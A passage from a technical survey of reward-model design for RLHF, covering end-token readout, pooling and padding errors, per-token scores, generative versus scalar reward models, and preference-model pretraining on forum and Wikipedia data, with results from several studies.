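Cheng and colleagues suggest that LLaMA had no end token in its pretraining and that fewer than 200,000 preference pairs were too few to learn a good representation of one. The first part is plausible. They trained for one pass through the data in batches of 64, about 1,400 steps, at a learning rate of one millionth. With Adam, the optimiser most such projects use, a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an untrained end-token vector would have stayed almost where it began, with no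 entry moving much more than 0.0014.

The second part fits less well with the earlier experiment. Askell and colleagues saw the benefit even without preference-model pretraining, and their summarisation data had only 64,000 pairs. The amount of preference data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Whether the model had already been trained on the token probably matters more, and theirs would have been trained on a start-of-sequence token.

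The two experiments also differed in how they used the last text token. Askell and colleagues kept a next-token prediction loss during fine-tuning, so without an end token the final hidden state had to both predict the next token and produce the score. The LLaMA models in the pooling test were trained only to rank responses. Nobody has separated these possibilities by repeating the comparison on a model that has already learned to finish its answers with the end token. Huang and colleagues start from such a model, since their supervised stage places the end token after every summary, and their reward model reads the score at that token.

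Some developers add a token solely for scoring. OpenAI's newer systems used a dedicated reward token, according to a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Huang and colleagues cite. POLAR, a 2025 reward model that trains mostly without human labels, also uses one.

### Other ways of pooling

Two experiments from 2026 gave differing results on how much the choice of pooling matters. In tests by Yang and colleagues, using the last token of each response averaged 64.8% across the six benchmarks, and using the mean of the response's hidden states averaged 64.6%. Combining the first and last tokens gave between 62.7% and 63.4%. One of the benchmarks has 240 examples and another has 495, so the 0.2-point gap is too small to favour the last token over the mean.

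Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, found that using more than one position helped. Their reward model judges questions written by peer reviewers of scientific papers. It has three classifiers instead of a scalar head trained on pairs. The classifiers predict whether a question shows effort, cites evidence and engages with the paper's content. With the underlying language model frozen, pooling the last 50 tokens raised average accuracy from 69% to 72%, and pooling the last 128 gave 71%.

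The annotated set contained only 572 question-paper pairs, so a three-point gain on the held-out part may reflect only a handful of labels. But pooling 50 tokens improved results by three or four points in all four versions Sharma and colleagues tried, which combined two kinds of head with a frozen or trainable language model.

The amount of training may explain most of these differences. With enough training, a network can learn to collect the relevant information at whichever position the head reads, so the choice of readout makes little difference. With little training, the hidden states remain close to what pretraining produced, and the choice matters more. Yang and colleagues trained for three passes over 73,000 examples and found almost no difference between the last token and the mean. The LLaMA test used one pass with very small updates and showed clear gaps, and the classifiers for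 reviewers' questions had at most about 360 training steps. This explanation remains a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

### Padding errors

Every text in a batch must have the same length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. An attention mask, separate from the causal mask, marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0 so that the network ignores the padding. The code then has to find the last real token, and a common mistake is to pick the token before it.

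Take a response of three tokens, followed by an end token and two padding tokens. Programmers usually count positions from zero:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x1 | x2 | x3 | END | PAD | PAD |
| Attention mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches the padding id, separate ids | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Matches the padding id, shared id | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

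The last 1 in the mask is at position 3, which is correct. Huang and colleagues instead find the first padding token and subtract one from its position. If the end and padding tokens have separate ids, the first padding token is at position 4, so this rule also gives 3. But many projects reuse the end token as padding. The first match is then the end token at position 3, so the rule gives position 2, the last word of the response.

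This error does not necessarily ruin a reward model. If the same code runs in training and in use, the model learns to produce its score at the last text token, which worked well for LLaMA. The error does damage when the code differs, for example when the training code relies on the mask and the serving code looks for the padding id. The score is then read from a position where the head was never trained. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the end token scores 0.65 and the question mark just before it scores 0.24. A gap of that size between two responses would correspond to a 60% preference.

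The side of the padding also matters. When a model generates text, new tokens go on the right, so the software pads the prompts on the left to line up their ends. For a text with two padding tokens on the left and four real tokens, the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Counting the real tokens and subtracting one gives position 3, but the end token is at position 5. Taking the highest position with a 1 in the mask works whichever side the padding is on.

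Once the masks are right, the padding side should hardly matter. Huang and colleagues measured an average score difference of about 0.0005 between left and right padding for their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. But Cheng and colleagues found that training with left padding noticeably reduced accuracy on two datasets the model hadn't trained on. They suggest this is because right padding is closer to how LLaMA was trained, though an effect this large could also come from how their code handled positions.

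They also compared ways of shortening texts longer than their 512-token limit. Cutting from the right gave the worst results on the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, unsurprisingly, because it removes the end of the response. Cutting from the left removes the start of the conversation and leaves the response as complete as possible.

Sharing an id can also harm the policy. Training code usually ignores padding when it computes the loss, so it ignores the end token too if both have the same id. Huang and colleagues warn that the policy then never learns to stop and often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. A response cut off at the limit has no end token, so a reward model trained only on end tokens can't score it meaningfully.

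They give every response without an end token a fixed reward of −1, and they believe the original summarisation project did the same. This makes the reward well defined and usually discourages rambling. But −1 is a penalty only if the response would have scored higher by stopping. In one of their examples, a complete summary from the supervised model scores −3.4, so leaving out the end token would have raised its reward to −1.

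### What do scores at earlier tokens mean?

A developer can apply the scalar head at every position, because the network computes a hidden state for each one. But in standard training the loss depends only on the final score, so the head's outputs at earlier positions aren't trained toward any particular value and have no clear meaning.

Huang and colleagues found that scores before the end token were almost always negative in all their reward models. In one summary, which starts with "Been with GF for", the first five tokens score between −4.5 and −7.0. The score is still −1.8 two tokens before the end token, and it reaches 0.65 at the end token. The negative scores don't mean that the summary was terrible until its last few words.

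Nikulkov tested intermediate scores by comparing the chosen and rejected responses using the score halfway through each one. Seven standard reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, ranked the pair correctly between 48% and 60% of the time at the halfway point and between 84% and 94% at the end. The models were mostly close to guessing at the halfway point, though even a perfect judge would make some mistakes there, since the second half of a response can change which one is better.

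In temporally coherent reward modelling, Nikulkov tries to make every intermediate score a forecast of the final one. The method adds two penalties to the pairwise loss. If r_k is the score at token k and r_K is the score at the last token, the penalties for one response are:

lookahead = sum over k of (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness = sum over k of (r_k − r_(k+1))²

Because the first penalty is squared, it is lowest when the score at a token equals the average final score of responses that begin the same way. If half of those responses end with a score of 2 and half with −1, that average is 0.5. The second penalty discourages jumps in score between neighbouring tokens, since most tokens hardly affect quality. For both penalties, training treats the later score as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by moving the final score toward the earlier ones.

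| Base model | Standard, halfway | Coherent, halfway | Standard, final | Coherent, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

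Accuracy at the halfway point rose for every model, while accuracy at the end barely changed. Nikulkov summarises the improvement as going from 50% to as much as 88.9%, but the 88.9% is for the 32-billion-parameter model, which started at 60.1%. The largest gain was 33.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B.

The new scores can help locate mistakes. In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The coherent model's score falls sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow, while the standard model's scores fluctuate throughout. The new scores can also replace PPO's value model, since both predict the final reward. Using one network as both the reward model and the value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with no loss in the policy's quality.

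Because a forecast depends on what usually comes next, it still doesn't measure the quality of the text so far. A poor opening that writers tend to correct could score higher than a good one that they tend to spoil. Nikulkov acknowledges this and also reports that the scores only approximately equal the averages they should match.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Chan, Sun and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and divides its final score among the tokens. Each token's share is set by its attention weight in the model's last layer, which determines how much the final position draws on that token. If a three-token response scores 2 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tokens receive 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The developer can also distribute only part of the score this way and assign the rest to the final token.

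The shares add up to the original score, so a complete response earns the same total reward as before. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that a policy optimal for the divided reward is also optimal for the original one. They report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue. The method adds almost no computation because the reward model has already computed the attention weights.

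But attention weights are a poor guide to which tokens are good. They are never negative, so if a response has a positive score, every token receives a positive share, including any mistakes. The shares also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. If a developer subtracts 3 from every score, the ranking of complete responses stays the same, but the three tokens above receive −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so the most rewarded token becomes the most penalised.

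Nikulkov compared both methods on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution to a maths problem. Dividing the score by attention reached an average F1 (a combined measure of accuracy) of 24.7, and a coherent reward model trained on maths data reached 44.9. Neither was trained with labels for individual steps. A 72-billion-parameter model trained with such labels reached 78.3.

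The score can also be built from all the tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and treats the log-ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities as the reward. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it has a value at every point in the response. In Nikulkov's tests, models of this kind were 74% to 80% accurate halfway through a response, but on complete responses they were 6 to 11 points less accurate than standard reward models. Huang and colleagues also found lower accuracy with DPO at all three model sizes they tried. They suggest, among other reasons, that a scalar head can easily change the score a lot, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

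### Written verdicts instead of a scalar

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and gives its judgement as text. It might take two responses, write out some reasoning and then name the better one. Some of these models are trained specifically for the task, and others are general chatbots following instructions. GRAM, a generative reward model from 2025, learns partly from unlabelled responses.

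Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of readout on six benchmarks of responses about images and videos. In four, the reward model picks the better of two responses, and in the other two it picks the best of four.

| Model | Parameters | Readout | Average accuracy | Evaluations to rank four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' model | 4 billion | scalar, all responses together | 71.2% | 1 |
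| GPT-5 | undisclosed | written verdict | 69.5% | 6 |
| R1-Reward | 7 billion | written reasoning and verdict | 66.5% | 6 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 7 billion | scalar, one response at a time | 63.0% | 4 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 7 billion | scalar, one response at a time | 61.4% | 4 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 7 billion | written verdict | 49.2% | 6 |

Neither readout is consistently better. R1-Reward scores higher than both of the ordinary scalar models of its size, but LLaVA-Critic scores far lower than they do, partly because it was trained only on images and did badly on video. The averages also hide large differences. GPT-5 correctly chose the best of four responses about images 87.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the 4-billion-parameter scalar model. Results for text alone could also differ.

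The more informative comparison uses each language model in three ways. When Yang and colleagues simply prompted Molmo2-4B, an open model, to judge responses, it averaged 59.7%. After training on about 73,000 examples with a scalar head that scored each response separately, it averaged 54.0%. Trained on the same data with a head that scored all the responses in one pass, it averaged 64.8%. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 63.5%, 63.0% and 65.1%, in the same order.

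For these small models, an ordinary scalar head did no better than prompting the model for a verdict. Reading the candidates together helped more than changing whether the model gave a score or a verdict. Dong and colleagues had found similar evidence for text, where their pairwise model made a large gain in reasoning. But when the model reads the candidates together, a score may depend on the other responses in the batch and on their order, because the causal mask gives later responses access to earlier ones but not the reverse. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order in training to keep the model from favouring certain positions.

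Generative models need much more computation than scalar models. A scalar model processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel and then does one small calculation, whereas a generative model produces its verdict one token at a time. If it generates 500 tokens of reasoning per pair, ranking four responses by comparing all six pairs takes 3,000 generation steps. Asking for the best of the four directly would take less computation, and it made almost no difference to GPT-5's accuracy, but R1-Reward's accuracy on the image task fell from 58.8% to 40.0%.

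Scoring all the candidates in one pass saves computation even compared with an ordinary scalar model. With four responses about a video, it was up to 3.9 times as fast, because the network processed the video once instead of four times. The saving was about half that for images, where the text of the responses makes up more of the input.

A generative model takes more compute, but it also writes an explanation, which a developer can check for errors. Yang and colleagues list the lack of such an explanation as a limitation of their model. MM-RLHF-Reward, another 7-billion-parameter model in their comparison, writes a critique of each response and then uses it to score the response with a scalar head. This takes two passes per response, and the model averaged only 56.1%, below both of the scalar models that wrote no critique.

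## How is preference-model pretraining done?

Preference-model pretraining (PMP) trains the future reward model on comparisons from public websites before fine-tuning on human rankings. The recipe that Askell and colleagues published in 2021 has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts for which votes or edits on a website show which text people preferred.
2. Convert each pair into two comparisons between a GOOD label and a BAD label.
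3. Append an end token to every text, and read the score there.
4. Train the model once through the comparisons, adding a next-token prediction loss to the pairwise loss.
5. Fine-tune the model on a smaller set of pairs that people have ranked.

### Three public sources

| Source | Better text | Worse text | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | an answer with a higher vote score | an answer to the same question with a lower score | 5.8 million | 59,000 |
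| Reddit | a thread ending in the comment with more upvotes | the same thread ending in a comment with fewer | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| Wikipedia | a section after an editor has undone suspected vandalism | the same section before the repair | 1.4 million | 14,000 |

StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known being the programming site Stack Overflow. The two texts in a pair contain the same question, marked "Question:", but each has a different answer, marked "Answer:".

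A Reddit text contains the original post and a chain of comments, each with its author's username. Askell and colleagues filtered out deleted comments and comments by bots. They kept only about 50 forums that they believed had the best data, including ones where historians and scientists answer questions. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's behaviour, because it overlaps with the commonsense morality test they planned to use.

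Wikipedia publishes the full edit history of every page, and editors often note why they made a change. Askell and colleagues searched these notes for edits that reverted suspected vandalism, such as false or irrelevant statements. They made one pair from each section that the edit changed, which kept the texts much shorter than whole pages. They also removed links, citations, tables and image placeholders. These pairs probably have more reliable labels than the forum pairs, since a vandalised section is nearly always worse, while a popular answer may be only slightly better than its rival, or no better.

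The researchers trained models on each source separately and on a mixture of all three. The mixture used each of the 8.3 million pairs once, so about 70% of it came from StackExchange.

Later evidence supports that emphasis. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, the model trained on StackExchange averaged 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora, another question-and-answer site. StackExchange also led on the other four measures. Filtering out pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the votes improved the Quora model on every benchmark but made less difference for StackExchange. The researchers used about 15 million pairs for their main training run, all from StackExchange.

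Much of a forum's content can't be used this way, because a pair needs two replies with different vote totals. Wang and colleagues found that most StackExchange posts have only one reply and that many replies have no votes.

Anyone reproducing this step can start from Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset of more than 10 million pairs. It includes up to ten pairs per question, but Askell and colleagues drew only two answers from each question, so keeping one pair for each would be closer to their method. It would also avoid reusing answers across many shuffled pairs, which led to overfitting when Ouyang and colleagues did this with human rankings.

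### From votes to a label

For StackExchange, Askell and colleagues convert each answer's votes into a score:

score = round(log₂(1 + upvotes)), plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

Suppose the accepted answer to a question has 14 upvotes. The base-2 logarithm of 15 is about 3.9, which rounds to 4, and acceptance adds 1, so the answer's score is 5. Another answer has 3 upvotes and was not accepted, so its score is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2. The accepted answer becomes the better text in the pair.

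Without the bonus for acceptance, the scores are:

| Upvotes | 0 | 1 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 11–21 | 22–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An answer with a negative vote total gets a score of −1. Two answers with the same score can't form a pair, so the difference between 2 and 4 upvotes, or between 100 and 120, has no effect. Acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes scores the same as an unaccepted answer with 5 to 10, and lower than one with 11.

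The scores only determine which answer in a pair is better, so a pair scored 5 and 2 has the same weight in training as a pair scored 5 and 4.

Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule. They score each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, add one point if it was accepted, and prefer the answer with the higher score, however small the gap. An answer scoring 101 therefore beats one scoring 100, which looks like a noisy label. To check, they trained separate models on pairs with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more, and concluded that the size of the gap didn't matter.

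Their results are a little less uniform than that. On RewardBench, the pairs with the smallest gaps gave 79.9% accuracy and the other groups gave between 84.2% and 85.5%. On RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, accuracy instead fell from 75.2% with the smallest gaps to 71.1% with the largest. No group was best overall, so there is little reason to think the details of the rounding rule matter.

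### Turning a ranking into good-or-bad labels

A developer could train on these pairs directly with the pairwise loss. Askell and colleagues found that it was better to binarise them first, replacing each pair with two comparisons. If A is the text with the accepted answer and B is the text with the 3-upvote answer, the comparisons are:

GOOD: A > BAD: A

BAD: B > GOOD: B

After binarisation, both sides of each comparison contain the same question and answer, and only the label at the front differs. The model has to learn to prefer the GOOD label for the accepted answer and the BAD label for the other one. Binarisation doubles the number of comparisons in the mixture from 8.3 million to 16.6 million.

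The effect is easier to see in the loss. Let d(A) be the score of "GOOD: A" minus the score of "BAD: A", and define d(B) in the same way. The losses for one original pair are:

ranked loss = log(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

binarised loss = log(1 + exp(−d(A))) + log(1 + exp(d(B)))

The ranked loss compares A with B, whereas the binarised loss classifies each text separately, treating d as the log-odds that the text is good. Sun and colleagues later proposed a similar classifier for reward modelling. If training added 10 to the scores of both labelled versions of A, d(A) and the loss would stay the same. The binarised loss therefore doesn't determine whether A should score higher than B when neither has a label, so the model has to learn this from fine-tuning on ranked pairs.

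The GOOD and BAD labels still preserve some information about how good an answer is. The 3-upvote answer is labeled BAD when paired with an accepted answer that has 14 upvotes, but it would be labeled GOOD if paired with an answer that has none. Across many questions, mediocre answers receive both labels, which keeps their log-odds close to zero.

Askell and colleagues compared the two versions by fine-tuning the resulting models on summarisation, HellaSwag and the Ethics tests. On average, the models with binarised pretraining were about 5 percentage points more accurate after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The gains varied considerably between tests.

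The result surprised some of the researchers, because reward models are supposed to learn a ranking, and in their other experiments comparison training had its biggest advantage over imitation on ranked tasks. Their explanation is that a model pretrained on rankings learns a definite order for texts, and fine-tuning must then undo whatever part of that order doesn't fit the new task. For example, the qualities that make an answer popular on a programming forum may be very different from those that make a summary good. Good-or-bad labels could teach the model to recognise the same qualities without also teaching it a fixed order.

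### The experiment with 676 symbols

To test this explanation, Askell and colleagues replaced text with symbols whose correct order they could control. They randomly ranked all 676 two-letter symbols from AA to ZZ. Each training text repeated one symbol several times. If AC ranked above PQ, for example, a text of repeated ACs counted as better than a text of repeated PQs.

The final task was to learn this control ranking. Before that, the researchers pretrained models on four altered versions of it, made by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. Askell and colleagues illustrate the four levels with five letters whose control order is A, B, C, D, E:

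| Scrambling | Swaps among 676 symbols | Five-letter illustration | Pairs still in the control order (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 10 | A, B, C, E, D | 98% |
| moderate | 40 | A, B, E, C, D | 93% |
| strong | 160 | A, D, E, C, B | 77% |
| very strong | 640 | C, D, E, A, B | 55% |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes each swap exchanges two symbols chosen at random. By that estimate, the most scrambled ranking kept little of the control order, since two unrelated rankings agree on half of all pairs.

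A fifth model trained on binary data, with symbols in the top half of the control ranking labelled GOOD and the rest BAD. A sixth had no preference pretraining. All six then learned the control ranking.

The more scrambled the pretraining ranking was, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it did worse than the model with no preference pretraining. This supports the idea that learning a mismatched ranking hinders fine-tuning, because a model that had learned nothing useful would have done no worse than one without preference pretraining. Binary pretraining worked about as well as the moderately scrambled ranking and better than the very strongly scrambled one.

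The experiment is weaker evidence on whether binarisation removes the burden. The GOOD and BAD labels came from the control ranking, so they were always correct for the final task, while the ranked datasets contained errors. With real data, the ranked and binarised versions have the same mismatch, because both come from the same votes. Binarising the scrambled rankings would have been a closer test.

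The result suggests that missing information does less harm than wrong information. The binary data give an order only for pairs with one symbol in each half of the ranking, which make up half of all pairs. Guessing the order of the rest gives 75% accuracy, slightly below that of the strongly scrambled ranking, yet binary pretraining worked about as well as pretraining on the moderately scrambled one. But labels from a real forum would contain errors, so the 5-point benefit measured on real tasks is better evidence for binarising than the symbol experiment is.

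### Adding next-token prediction to the loss

During preference-model pretraining, the model also keeps practising its original task. Askell and colleagues train it on a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = λ × pairwise loss + μ × language-modelling loss on the better text

The language-modelling loss is the usual next-token prediction loss, computed over all of the better text, including the question. The weights λ and μ are both 1.

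After binarisation, "the better text" can be the weaker answer with its correct label, as in the comparison BAD: B > GOOD: B. Applied literally, the combined loss therefore trains the model to write strong answers after GOOD and weak ones after BAD.

To find out whether both parts were needed, Askell and colleagues compared four versions of the stage:

| Preference-model pretraining | λ | μ | Performance after fine-tuning |
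|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | baseline |
| pairwise loss only | 1 | 0 | better with few fine-tuning pairs, worse with more |
| language-modelling loss only | 0 | 1 | about the same as the baseline |
| both losses | 1 | 1 | consistently better than the baseline |

The published curves show models pretrained on Reddit and fine-tuned on summarisation or HellaSwag. The researchers report similar results with their other datasets. All four cases used both losses in fine-tuning, so the differences must come from the preference pretraining.

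The language-modelling loss alone achieved little because it only continued the models' original pretraining, whose corpus had included StackExchange and Wikipedia. The pairwise loss alone also did poorly, which is more surprising. Askell and colleagues suggest that it tends to teach trivial features, such as text length or the frequency of certain tokens, which predict votes but don't carry over to other tasks. They think predicting the next token as well would force the model to keep features that reflect what the text says.

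Binarisation slightly complicates this hypothesis. Both texts in a comparison have the same length, so the model can't rank them by preferring longer texts. But it could still learn that GOOD usually goes with long answers and BAD with short ones.

*WorldPM* provides some evidence for the hypothesis. Longer StackExchange answers tend to get more votes, and Wang and colleagues measured how much their models relied on length. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer about 82% of the time when it was longer but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly level when the preferred answer was longer and kept improving when it was shorter. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with length than the votes did, but this correlation tended to weaken with more data and larger models.

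Models trained with the pairwise loss therefore do seem to learn length first, but training on more data can also reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues say they follow Askell's binary approach, yet the method they describe uses ordinary ranked pairs and only the pairwise loss, without GOOD or BAD labels or a language-modelling term. Their models still transferred to new preference data, so neither the labels nor the language-modelling term seems essential with 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters, although either might still help.

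Two later experiments tested the language-modelling term in ordinary reward-model training. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) were concerned that a new scalar head with random weights would distort useful features from pretraining. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, they gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model two heads on the same hidden states. One head produced the score, and the other kept learning to generate the chosen response.

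| Test | 400,000 pairs, score loss only | 400,000 pairs, both losses | 40,000 pairs, score loss only | 40,000 pairs, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 72.1% | 73.2% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 79.8% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 73.0% |

HHH-Alignment tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot responses. The extra loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, and it helped more when there was less training data. Both patterns would be expected if the loss prevents the model from relying on features specific to one dataset. But keeping the pretrained features entirely fixed by freezing the underlying layers did not work, and that model reached only 66.4% on HHH-Alignment with the larger dataset.

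Cheng and colleagues got mixed results with LLaMA-7B. They first trained reward models on fewer than 200,000 general preference pairs. The language-modelling term lowered accuracy on every test set, and a larger weight lowered it further. They then fine-tuned the models on specialised preferences. They had ChatGPT answer questions in the style of a researcher, a business manager, a poet or a talk-show host, and trained a separate reward model to prefer each style.

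The term was more useful in this second stage. With a weight of 0.1, the models retained more of their general preferences, and average accuracy on specialised preferences hardly changed (82.9%, compared with 83.1% without the term). With a weight of 1, that accuracy clearly fell. Askell and colleagues' equal weights may therefore not suit other datasets, especially since the balance also depends on how the code averages the language-modelling loss over tokens.

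### Training settings

The original recipe and its largest later version differ mainly in scale and in the loss:

| Setting | Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
| Original pairs | 8.3 million in the mixture | about 15 million |
| Format | binarised | ranked |
| Loss | pairwise and language modelling | pairwise |
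| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum text length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Pairs per batch | 512 | about 10,000 |
| Learning rate | one tenth of the pretraining rate, constant | 0.000003, constant after a warm-up |

The mixture contains 16.6 million binarised comparisons, so one pass through it in batches of 512 takes about 32,000 updates. Even if every text reached the length limit, the model would process about 34 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 400 billion used in language-model pretraining.

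A lower learning rate than in pretraining makes sense because the model already has useful features, which this stage is meant to adapt. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept the same three sources, 1,024-token limit and end token in their 2022 RLHF work, and again used one tenth of the pretraining learning rate.

Wang and colleagues tested some of these choices on a 7-billion-parameter model. Learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00001 gave similar results, with the middle one slightly ahead. Results kept improving as the batch size rose from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, which the researchers attribute to more accurate estimates of the loss. But every run had 256 updates, so the model with the largest batches also saw sixteen times as much data as the one with the smallest. The improvement could come from the larger batches, the extra data or both, so larger batches may not help a developer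 with a fixed number of pairs.

### Pretraining a text generator with preferences

Preference-model pretraining comes after language-model pretraining and produces a model that scores text. It is easy to confuse with the method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which uses preference scores during language-model pretraining to train a model that writes text.

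| | Preference-model pretraining | Pretraining with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a pretrained language model | a network with random parameters |
| Training data | pairs of texts with votes or edits | ordinary documents with a score for each sentence or line |
| Source of the preference signal | users of public websites | an existing scoring program |
| Result | a model that scores text | a model that writes text |

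Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using the scores. The most successful, conditional training, puts a special token before each sentence or line of code to mark it as good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds of text. When someone uses the model, the software supplies the good token first so that the model continues with good text instead of imitating the bad text it learned from.

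"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" reports experiments on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. The preference signals came automatically from a classifier for toxic comments, a detector for personal information and a program that checks Python code against a style guide. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the personal-information test, using feedback throughout pretraining worked better than adding it only for the second half.

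Conditional training puts a good or bad marker before a text and trains the model to predict what follows. The language-modelling loss in preference-model pretraining does the same with binarised pairs. Korbak and colleagues keep the resulting text generator, whereas Askell and colleagues keep the scalar head and fine-tune it on human rankings. Korbak and colleagues also need a scoring model before they can begin, and preference-model pretraining is one way to build it.

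## How much does preference-model pretraining help, and does the gain grow with scale?

Preference-model pretraining helps most when the model is large and there are few human-ranked pairs for fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy by fine-tuning models of seven sizes with and without this pretraining, and averaged the gain over summarisation, HellaSwag and the five Ethics tests.

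With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference-model pretraining clearly improved accuracy in the three models above about 1 billion parameters (2.7, 13 and 52 billion). The four smaller models showed no apparent benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. The paper presents these accuracies only in graphs, and its 5- and 2-point figures are for binarisation alone.

Both pair counts mean very short training. In batches of 32, 500 pairs make about 16 updates, and the learning rate was a hundredth of the one for language-model pretraining. A model that skips preference-model pretraining starts with an untrained scalar head, so some of the early advantage could come from having a head that already works. That probably isn't the main reason, because the small models also started with trained heads and gained nothing from them.

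How well a model predicted forum votes was an imperfect guide to how much the pretraining helped. Loss on held-out votes fell as models grew, but the 52-billion-parameter model didn't fit the trend. Askell and colleagues didn't know why, but suggested too little data, a limit on how predictable the votes are, or poorly chosen training settings as possible causes. That model still did significantly better than the smaller ones after fine-tuning.

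They also averaged two summarisation models, one pretrained on Reddit and the other on StackExchange. This raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Averaging cancels some errors when models make different mistakes, so these two probably made mostly the same ones despite learning from such different text.

In all these experiments, the test pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning pairs, and the researchers did not study how the benefit changes with the amount of forum data. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, addressed both limitations in 2025.

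### Three patterns in WorldPM

Wang and colleagues call their approach world preference modelling, or WorldPM. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over 15 million StackExchange pairs, roughly 30 billion tokens, and measured pairwise loss on twelve test sets during training. They did not fine-tune the models before testing, so forum votes were the models' only preference data.

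| Kind of test | Test sets | Basis for the correct choice | Loss as forum data increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | OffsetBias, LLMBar, the chat part of RM-Bench | the rejected response reads well but is wrong, off topic or incomplete | fell at all three sizes |
| Objective | six sets covering code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | a known answer or an automatic check | fell on all six only at 72 billion parameters |
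| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2, RMB helpfulness | the judgement of website users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | levelled off or rose |

On the adversarial tests, Wang and colleagues describe the fall as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor:

loss = c × D^(−a)

Here D is the number of pairs, and c and a are constants. If each doubling of D cut the loss by 5%, going from 1 million to 15 million pairs (about four doublings) would cut it by about 18%. Cutting it by another 18% would take about 225 million pairs in total. The paper gives no fitted values for a, and over so short a range a power law is hard to distinguish from other slowly flattening curves. More data clearly helped, though. Reward models are known to give high scores to fluent but wrong responses, and more forum data reduced this weakness even in the smallest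 model.

Results on the objective tests depended much more on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on a coding test and on instruction following, but its loss rose on another coding test and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability at a certain size, but they trained no models between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the change could be gradual. A plausible explanation for the improvement with size is that a model can learn from votes to prefer correct answers only if it can already recognise them, which larger models can do more often.

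On the subjective tests, more data did not help at any model size. The smallest model was clearly worse than the other two, but the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models did not differ notably.

A model's loss can rise without the model getting more choices wrong. Suppose a model orders 70% of pairs correctly and always leaves a gap of 1 between the two scores. Its average loss is 0.61. If training doubles every gap without changing any ordering, the loss rises to 0.73, because the wider gaps add more loss on the misordered pairs than they remove on the others. This could explain some of the rises in these tests.

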